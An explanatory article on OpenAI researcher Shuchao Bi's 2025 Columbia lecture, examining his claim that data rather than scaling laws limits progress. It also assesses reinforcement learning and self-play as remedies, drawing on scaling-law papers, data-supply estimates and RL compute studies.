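# Shuchao Bi's 2025 Columbia lecture on scaling, data and reinforcement learning

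## What was the lecture, and what did Bi say in it?

On 12 June 2025, OpenAI researcher Shuchao Bi gave a public lecture on artificial intelligence at Columbia University's engineering school in New York. The lecture was titled "Advancing the Frontier of Silicon Intelligence: the Past, Open Problems, and the Future". Bi described the history of machine learning as a long shift from hand-coded knowledge to systems that learn from data, then discussed what current models still lack. In his view, larger models still improve as predicted, good data has become the scarce resource, and further progress needs systems that explore and learn from the results.

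The lecture was one of Columbia's distinguished lectures. According to the event listing, Columbia University's *Distinguished Lecture* (2025), it ran from 11 a.m. to noon in the Davis Auditorium and was open to outsiders who registered in advance. The abstract described a review of the previous 15 years with "some intuition and historical context", followed by open problems. Zhou Yu, an associate professor of computer science and Bi's former classmate at Zhejiang University in China, introduced him.

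The main written record of the lecture is *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI*, a short report by Grant Currin that Columbia Engineering published two weeks later, on 26 June. It quotes thirteen of Bi's sentences from a talk scheduled for an hour, so much of his reasoning is missing. The rest of the written account comes from two paragraphs in an unsigned wiki entry.

### Bi's career

IQ.wiki's entry *Shuchao Bi* says he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Zhejiang University, then a master's in statistics and a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley. He spent the next eleven years at Google. From 2013 to 2019 he developed deep learning models for its advertising business. He then moved to YouTube, which Google owns, where he co-founded the short-video service YouTube Shorts and led the group responsible for its algorithms, including the ones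 that rank and recommend videos.

In May 2024 Bi joined OpenAI as head of post-training for multimodal models. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and a multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Columbia University said his work at OpenAI focused on multimodal models and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. So when Bi told his audience that reinforcement learning was part of the way forward, he was recommending a method he knew from practice and had a professional stake in.

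Bi left OpenAI soon after the lecture. In *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported for Bloomberg that Meta had hired him and three colleagues on Friday 27 June, fifteen days after it. They cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and Meta declined to comment. The Decoder (2025) credited the four with work on several OpenAI models, including o1 and o3, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, but did not specify what each had done. IQ.wiki lists Bi as a researcher at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, but it is a weak source because it dates the lab's founding to June 2024, a year too early. Whether he still held the post in December 2026 is uncertain.

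### The terms the argument needs

A language model is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") to turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model makes that prediction over and over across a very large collection of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The error is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two and about 4.6 if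 it was one in a hundred. The average loss over a large body of text that the model has not trained on measures how well it predicts, and a lower loss means better prediction.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. The version that shaped the field comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which established what the conference organizer AI Engineer describes as "empirical power-law relationships" between test loss and each of those quantities. The simplest form of a power law is L = a / X^b, where L is the loss, X is the quantity that grows, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b were 0.1, ten times as much X would cut the loss by about 21 percent, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by the same percentage. Improvement is therefore predictable, but each further step requires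 a much larger increase in X.

The scaling law has two limits that matter for Bi's argument. The simple formula for one quantity holds only while the others are not in short supply, so a developer who runs out of fresh text can stall without the law being wrong. The law also predicts loss rather than how useful the model's answers are, which has to be measured separately.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the system tries an action, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For a language model, the action is usually a piece of text. A common procedure has the model write several answers to one question, scores each of them, and raises the probability of the answers that did better than average. The scores may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running software tests.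 A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. The method requires a way to score answers, but not an example answer to imitate. The system must also produce a good answer at least occasionally before training can reinforce it, which is why discussions of the method often mention exploration, or trying actions whose results are uncertain.

### From Turing's child machine to the transformer

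Bi began with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. Columbia's report paraphrases Turing's idea as "simulating an infant brain and educating it into intelligence". That is close to his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, though Turing wrote of a child rather than an infant. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He hoped the child program would be fairly simple, because he imagined a child's brain as a new notebook with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets".

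The word "infant" better fits an earlier Turing text, his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which describes the infant's cortex as an unorganized machine that training could organize. According to IQ.wiki, Bi starts his history "around 1948", so he may well have had that report in mind. The date alone isn't conclusive, because Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, which includes a statistical model of English text, also appeared in 1948.

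Bi said of Turing's idea, "That's exactly what machine learning is", meaning that you build a system with "minimal human priors" and let it learn from data. A prior, in this sense, is an assumption that the designer builds in before the system has seen any examples. "Exactly" overstates the match, because Turing was undecided about how much to build in and considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference from the start. He also had a teacher in mind more than a large body of data. His scheme included a reward signal that would make the machine repeat whatever had led up to it, which is recognizably reinforcement learning. He saw the weakness of this method, which is that a pupil who gets only rewards and punishments can receive no more information than those signals carry. Still, Turing's scheme fits Bi's broader point that the designer supplies a way of learning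 and most of the knowledge comes from outside.

For decades, engineers instead built most working systems by first writing procedures that reduced a raw image or sound to a list of informative measurements, called features. Features for recognizing a face might include the position and direction of edges, while those for recognizing a spoken word might include the sound's energy in each frequency band. A fairly simple learning program then weighed the features against each other. The quality of the result depended heavily on the engineer's ingenuity, and features designed for faces were of little help with speech.

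Deep networks learn features from data instead of relying on people to design them. A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the final error, so that training can adjust the early layers, which compute the features, as well as the last one. In the usual textbook example, the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, a deep network trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs failed to put the right label among its top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time. The best competing entry, which used hand-designed features, failed 26.2 percent of the time.

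Bi described the general result as "wiping out decades of manual feature design". He added the condition "with sufficient data", which is important because on small datasets a well-chosen feature often still works better. It gives the program information that it has too few examples to discover. Bi started building deep learning models for Google's advertising business the year after that contest, so he had first-hand experience of the change.

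He then ran through a series of papers that he considered the most important of recent years. Columbia Engineering mentions two of their topics, generative adversarial networks and deep residual networks. Generative adversarial networks, from 2014, train two networks against each other, one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones, so that each learns from the other. Deep residual networks, from 2015, addressed the problem that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse even on its own training data. They add each block's input back to its output, so that a block has to learn only a correction and does no harm if it learns nothing. This made it possible to train networks of more than 150 layers. IQ.wiki adds Adam, a method from 2014 that sets a separate step size for each weight according to how large and how steady its recent adjustments have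 been. Residual connections and Adam are still widely used in large language models. Neither has any knowledge of images or language built in, which fits Bi's theme.

The next obstacle was labeling, because people had to identify what was in each of those 1.2 million photographs. Bi also traced the rise of self-supervised learning, which removes the need for human labels by hiding part of the data and training the network to predict it from the rest. Pretraining on text is the most successful case, since the text itself contains the correct answers. Training material was no longer limited to what people could be paid to annotate and could include more or less whatever they had written and put online, a far larger but still finite supply.

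To use so much text, researchers needed a network that could process it quickly. The standard networks for language in the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running summary. They could not start processing the thousandth token until they had finished the 999th, so they made poor use of chips built to do thousands of calculations at once. They also had to preserve any information they needed from the start of a passage through every later update of the summary.

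The transformer, which eight researchers (most of them at Google) introduced in 2017, does without the running summary. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens it may use, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This operation, called attention, lets the network use a name from several pages back directly when it processes a pronoun. During training, attention runs for all positions at once as a few large matrix multiplications, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

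Bi called the transformer "the most important architecture of the last decade" and gave three reasons: "It's massively parallelizable, data-efficient, and it scales beautifully." Its design makes it parallelizable, and the success of large language models since 2017, nearly all of which have used transformers or close relatives, supports the claim that it scales well. The claim that it is data-efficient is more doubtful. Transformers do make better use of text than the recurrent networks they replaced. In image recognition, however, Google researchers found in 2020 that transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were trained on about a million images, and overtook them only with far more. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, while transformers have to learn more from the data. Bi seems to have recognized this difficulty, since IQ.wiki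 lists data efficiency among the open problems he named.

According to Columbia's summary, Bi concluded from this history that scaling compute and data, "not hand-coded knowledge", had brought the leaps in performance. This view is familiar in the field. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued much the same in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

### The open problems

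In the second half, Bi said that current models fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as the ability to generalize across domains, adapt to new tasks and interact with environments. "The scaling laws aren't failing, the data is," he said. He called for more efficient learning algorithms and better data, "especially utility-aligned data", a phrase Columbia's report does not define. He suggested that reinforcement learning and curiosity-driven exploration could provide the missing abilities, and he thought models that can search, explore and generate new hypotheses would be key to discovery. He closed by saying that every few months something once thought impossible becomes real, and that this should make people question what they still think is impossible.

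### Reception

Columbia's report describes a packed auditorium and includes the full recording. Few independent sources discuss the lecture. The news stories about Bi later that month were about his move to Meta, and Gurman and Wagner did not mention Columbia.

IQ.wiki's summary of the talk matches Columbia's report on the main line, from self-supervised learning and transformers through scaling to the shortage of high-quality data. It puts more emphasis on Bi's concessions, including the limits of AI's reasoning, and on his hopes, including that AI would help with scientific discovery and personal learning. Neither account reports that he discussed self-play, in which a system learns from games or tasks set by copies of itself. Neither includes any remarks on AI safety, though he may have made some.

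## Was Bi right that the data is failing and not the scaling laws?

When Bi said "The scaling laws aren't failing, the data is", AI researchers had been arguing for months about whether pretraining was reaching its limits. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the model used ten times more pretraining than its predecessor, and OpenAI "quietly retired" it.

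Bi thought gains from scaling were shrinking because developers could no longer supply the data the scaling law assumes, not because the law had stopped holding for very large models. The written accounts don't record him discussing another possible explanation: the law predicts shrinking gains even when it holds and developers have enough data.

### Two versions of the law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, made data look like a minor concern. It advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training text. GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

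Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but used about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change as correcting a mistake. The change also meant that developers could run short of text.

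Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. The constants A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

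For Chinchilla, the model term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent on geometric average. Ten times the parameters would lower the loss to 1.89, and ten times the data would lower it to 1.86. If the data stays fixed, no model can get below 1.85. This is the strongest argument for Bi's diagnosis, because a developer without new text gains little from a bigger model.

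The example depends on the constants, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the original paper's figures and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Their unrounded constants give the following results for the same cases.

| Case | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
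|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the data | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited data, same parameters | 1.77 | 1.90 |

In the original fit, adding data helps considerably more than adding parameters, but in the corrected fit they help about equally. In both fits, fixed data limits what a bigger model can do, but only the original makes data look like the tighter constraint at this scale.

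### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In the 2022 version, they warned that high-quality text could run out before 2026. They were less pessimistic in the 2024 revision, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Kaifeng Lyu, a machine learning researcher at Tsinghua University, cited Epoch in 2026 lecture slides for the possibility that public data will run out as early as 2028.

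Developers were still well short of that total when Bi spoke. Alibaba had trained Qwen3, released six weeks before the lecture, on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest figures any developer had disclosed.

Training computation gives another way to check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.) backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there says Anthropic's very largest models may exceed it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens,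 or 6 percent of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Using the whole stock at that ratio would take nearly 300 times as much computation.

Developers use text faster than this, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The total also doesn't show how much text exists on any particular subject, and there is far less on advanced mathematics than on celebrities. Still, if the data was failing in 2025, a general shortage of text was probably not the reason. Bi himself asked for "fundamentally better data", which is a complaint about quality.

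### Repeating, filtering and rewriting

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 experiments with up to 900 billion training tokens and fitted a formula for the value of repeated data. By that formula, four passes over a text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, so very little is lost. Sixteen passes are as useful as one pass over about 10.6 times as much, and further repetition can't raise that figure above about 16.

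Better training methods can add to this. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computation. They penalized large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, which stops a model from memorizing text it sees repeatedly, and they combined the predictions of several models. Together these changes improved results as much as having about five times more data would have. This is the sort of "more efficient learning algorithm" Bi asked for, though so far it has worked only at a scale tens of thousands of times smaller than a commercial model's.

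Filtering, by contrast, trades quantity for quality. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens of web text and kept about 4 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that selection did about as well on MMLU as Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, using less than a sixth of the computation. Much of the discarded text was duplicate or junk, but such strict filtering also makes the supply run out sooner. A developer with more computation then has to either loosen the filter or repeat the good text, which eventually stops helping.

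The other option is to have a language model write more text. Results depend heavily on how this text is mixed with ordinary text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that training only on web pages reworded by a model was no better than training on the originals. But with one third reworded text and two thirds ordinary web text, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, compared rewording with repetition in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 percent accuracy on short factual questions, while one pass over ten different rewordings gave 28.9 percent.

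A known danger of this is model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear because each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before. Keeping the human text in the mixture largely prevents it. Rewording also adds no facts beyond those in the source and the rewriting model, so it makes limited data easier to learn from but adds little new information. That has to come from somewhere else, such as the checked solutions that reinforcement learning produces.

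Bi doesn't define "utility-aligned data", but these results suggest a meaning. The loss counts every token equally, so predicting a token in a cookie notice counts as much as predicting one in a proof. Utility-aligned data could be text chosen or written because it teaches what users need, such as worked solutions and code that passes its tests. This is an interpretation, and Bi, who had spent years ranking videos for YouTube, may equally have meant data selected by some measure of its value to people.

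### Smaller gains without a shortage

The formula also shows how quickly gains shrink even when good text is unlimited. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and repeatedly uses ten times more computation, scaling up parameters and fresh data equally. By the original fit, the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, then to 1.81, then to 1.78. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much added computation as the first and brings about 70 percent as much improvement, so each added unit of computation achieves about a fourteenth as much. Disappointing gains from the second step would therefore not be evidence that the data was failing.

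To support Bi, a developer would have to show that large models do worse than the formula predicts, and that the data is the reason. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing this. It studies more than 400 models and traces sub-scaling, where performance improves more slowly than the usual laws predict, to two main causes. One is "high data density", meaning that the added text largely repeats what the model has already seen, which is very much what Bi described. The other is a poor division of resources between model size and data, which better text would not fix.

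A model can also disappoint its developers by reaching the loss they planned for but doing worse than they expected on the tasks they care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from the results of smaller models, and found that the scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases.

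The constants in a scaling law depend partly on the data, so it is also hard to separate the two as Bi's sentence does. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) links scaling laws to a pattern in natural data, which has a few very common regularities and many increasingly rare ones. A larger model or dataset captures more of the rare regularities, but each new one helps less often. Different text should then give a different law. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* with more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a text collection. They found that removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting all change how loss scales. So when a developer's data gets worse, its scaling law gets worse too. Bi's distinction makes sense only if "the scaling laws" means the general power-law shape, and he was probably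 right that this shape had not failed.

### Pretraining since the lecture

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that help to test whether pretraining had stalled. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

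This rules out the idea that scarce data had halted pretraining, but its implications for Bi's diagnosis are less clear. The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period that Bi was explaining in June 2025 had more to do with engineering than with a shortage of text. But gw relies on public remarks and guesswork about which models share a pretraining run. The sample is also all code, and Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that some gains may come from decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix, which would be an improvement in the data.

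The evidence on efficiency favors the other half of Bi's prescription. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. GPT-4.5 was rated 2.09, against 1.60 for the GPT-4 of March 2023. Ten times the pretraining and nearly two years of other improvements had therefore added 0.49 units, a little less than the best models usually gained in one year.

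The researchers then compared capability with the computation used in training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the same work, reports that developers needed about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, fifteen months of better methods raise capability as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. Kaplan likewise wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

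The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, put the yearly gain at about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, by tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least computation. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less computation without any great advance. That objection is a good reason to prefer the sixfold figure.

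None of these estimates isolates the gain from algorithms in the narrow sense. Researchers estimate the effect of added computation and credit the rest of the gain to better methods, so the rest includes cleaner text and synthetic data as well as new architectures. The estimates also measure savings in computation, whereas the data problem Bi describes calls for methods that learn more from each token. A smaller model trained on the same text saves computation but no data. To separate savings in computation from savings in data, outsiders would need each model's loss, size, training text and the computation it used. Raschka asked for part of this, a version of OpenAI's chart with computation on the horizontal axis.

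## Can reinforcement learning and self-play make up for scarce data?

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of human text by having a model write its own training material and rewarding the attempts that succeed. According to Columbia Engineering, Bi told his audience what AGI requires, then added, "That's where reinforcement learning and curiosity-driven exploration come in." This presents reinforcement learning more as a route to broader abilities than as a cure for a data shortage. According to IQ.wiki, he named "generating high-quality data" as an open problem. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for solving it, but he doesn't make that connection in either account. The idea of using self-play to supply the tasks comes from other researchers.

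### One training step

Suppose the task is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight solutions, and a program compares each final answer with 204. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Say that two of the eight match. In group-relative policy optimization, a widely used procedure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each solution then gets a score:

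score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make tokens in correct solutions more probable and tokens in wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the scores. It also limits how much any one update can change a token's probability, because eight samples are little evidence. The score applies to the whole solution, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The useful steps stand out only over many samples.

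If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem that the model solves half the time gives a mix of right and wrong solutions in about 99 percent of groups of eight, compared with about 8 percent for a problem that it solves 1 percent of the time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that leaving unmixed groups out of the calculation raised the performance that training eventually reached. So did permanently dropping any problem that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder problems with checkable answers, and these are also scarce.

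However, a model can learn from the same problem many times. Khatri and colleagues trained on repeated passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model writes new solutions on every pass, so it can keep learning from a problem as long as it sometimes fails to solve it. This takes a lot of computation, because a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information about a solution whose reasoning could run to 12,288 tokens. In pretraining, the model would have received a correct answer for each of those tokens. Turing saw the same weakness in teaching by reward and punishment.

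### Self-play as a source of tasks

A learner wins about half its games against an equal opponent, and mixed results are most common at that win rate. A copy of the learner stays an equal opponent as the learner improves, so nobody has to write harder problems.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the classic example. Its network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these outputs to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After AlphaZero played many games against itself, training moved the network's probabilities toward the search's choices and its estimates toward the actual results. One of the developers told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo Zero, the system before it, had started from completely random play and become much better than the original AlphaGo, which had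 learned from human games first. AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from the rules alone.

In board games, self-play replaced human data entirely because the system could generate as many positions as it could use, and the rules determined the result of every game. Most tasks people give a language model have neither an unlimited supply of examples nor fixed rules for judging the result.

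*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether playing games could teach a language model skills that are useful elsewhere. The model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The only reward came at the end of each game, when the winner received +1 and the loser −1. Because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, the training program kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and reinforced play that beat that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

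Training lasted 400 steps on eight processors and included no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
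| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Copies that trained against a fixed opponent improved for a while and then stalled. Against one of Google's Gemini models, the learner's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 percent, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploiting patterns in the opponent's play. In self-play, the win rate against a slightly older copy stayed between 50 and 53 percent throughout.

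The gains in the first three rows are large, but those models had received little or no training in answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had instruction training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating a much larger model, gained 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 percent, nearly as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and can't teach algebra, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of what the model already knew. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model worked through cases one by one about as often in games (72 percent) as in mathematics (71 percent). That fits their claim that the games taught a transferable habit, but it doesn't establish that the games were the cause.

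Self-play also has weaker theoretical support outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the kind that AlphaZero and SPIRAL use. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that guarantees a player a certain average result against any opponent, and suitable forms of self-play approach it. The guarantee disappears when there are more players or when players benefit from cooperating. For example, two copies of a model might learn to drive on the left and do well until they meet someone who drives on the right. Mathematics has no opponent, and a model rewarded for stumping its copy may produce long, messy calculations that are of no use to anyone.

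One reasonable reply is that SPIRAL uses the games only as practice for other tasks. The case for it then depends on results like those in the table, where the gains are modest for models that already reason well. Other systems replace the games with different tasks. In Absolute Zero, from 2025, one model both writes coding tasks and solves them, and running the code checks the answers. The task-setter gets no reward if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise gets more for harder tasks. This controls difficulty but doesn't make the tasks useful. In SPICE, from later that year, the task-setter writes questions from documents that the solver can't see. This bases the questions on real content but requires human text again.

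### How returns grow with computation

If reinforcement learning uses computation in place of data, its value depends on how much computation each improvement takes. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on this question and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems solved after C units of computation, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computation the model needs to make half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a model makes 90 percent of that gain by the time C reaches three times M, and 99 percent by ten times M. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of training closely predicted the next 50,000.

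The formula holds the model and the training data fixed, so A is the limit for one model trained on one set of problems with one method, all of which can change. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer solutions also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. This suggests that reinforcement learning builds on pretraining and can't simply replace it.

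The ceiling is hard to locate from ordinary training runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the curve flattens. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

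Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning.

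Ord then estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. In his view, the early gains had required little extra computation only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9 percent to the total computation used in training. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

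The millionfold figure is uncertain because it depends on several rough conversions and starts from charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. It also assumes that methods stay the same, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much changing the method can affect results. Ord's narrower point, that the cheap gains are nearly over, doesn't depend on those conversions. By his estimate, developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second increase of that size would multiply the total cost about a millionfold.

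Ord also thought that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from enabling models to think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, sees this more favorably. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) points out that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent, which left a lot of room to spend more on hard questions. Developers can also avoid paying the full expense each time by training cheaper models on long solutions that pass a check. DeepSeek made the distilled model in the SPIRAL table this way, from about 800,000 examples. For a developer short of good data, these solutions may be the most useful product of reinforcement learning.

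### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, so some researchers doubt that it gives models new abilities. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems, apparently because training had narrowed the range of approaches the models tried.

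Nvidia's ProRL project reached the opposite conclusion a month later. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Longer and more varied training may let unusual approaches build on one another. AlphaZero, which started with random moves, shows that reinforcement learning can in principle produce nearly all of a system's skill.

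Whether a model counts as having an ability depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so by Yue's measure it already has the ability, but a user who gets only one answer will see it fail 98 percent of the time. The distinction between gaining an ability and becoming more reliable is even less useful for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training could therefore make a practically impossible task feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step.

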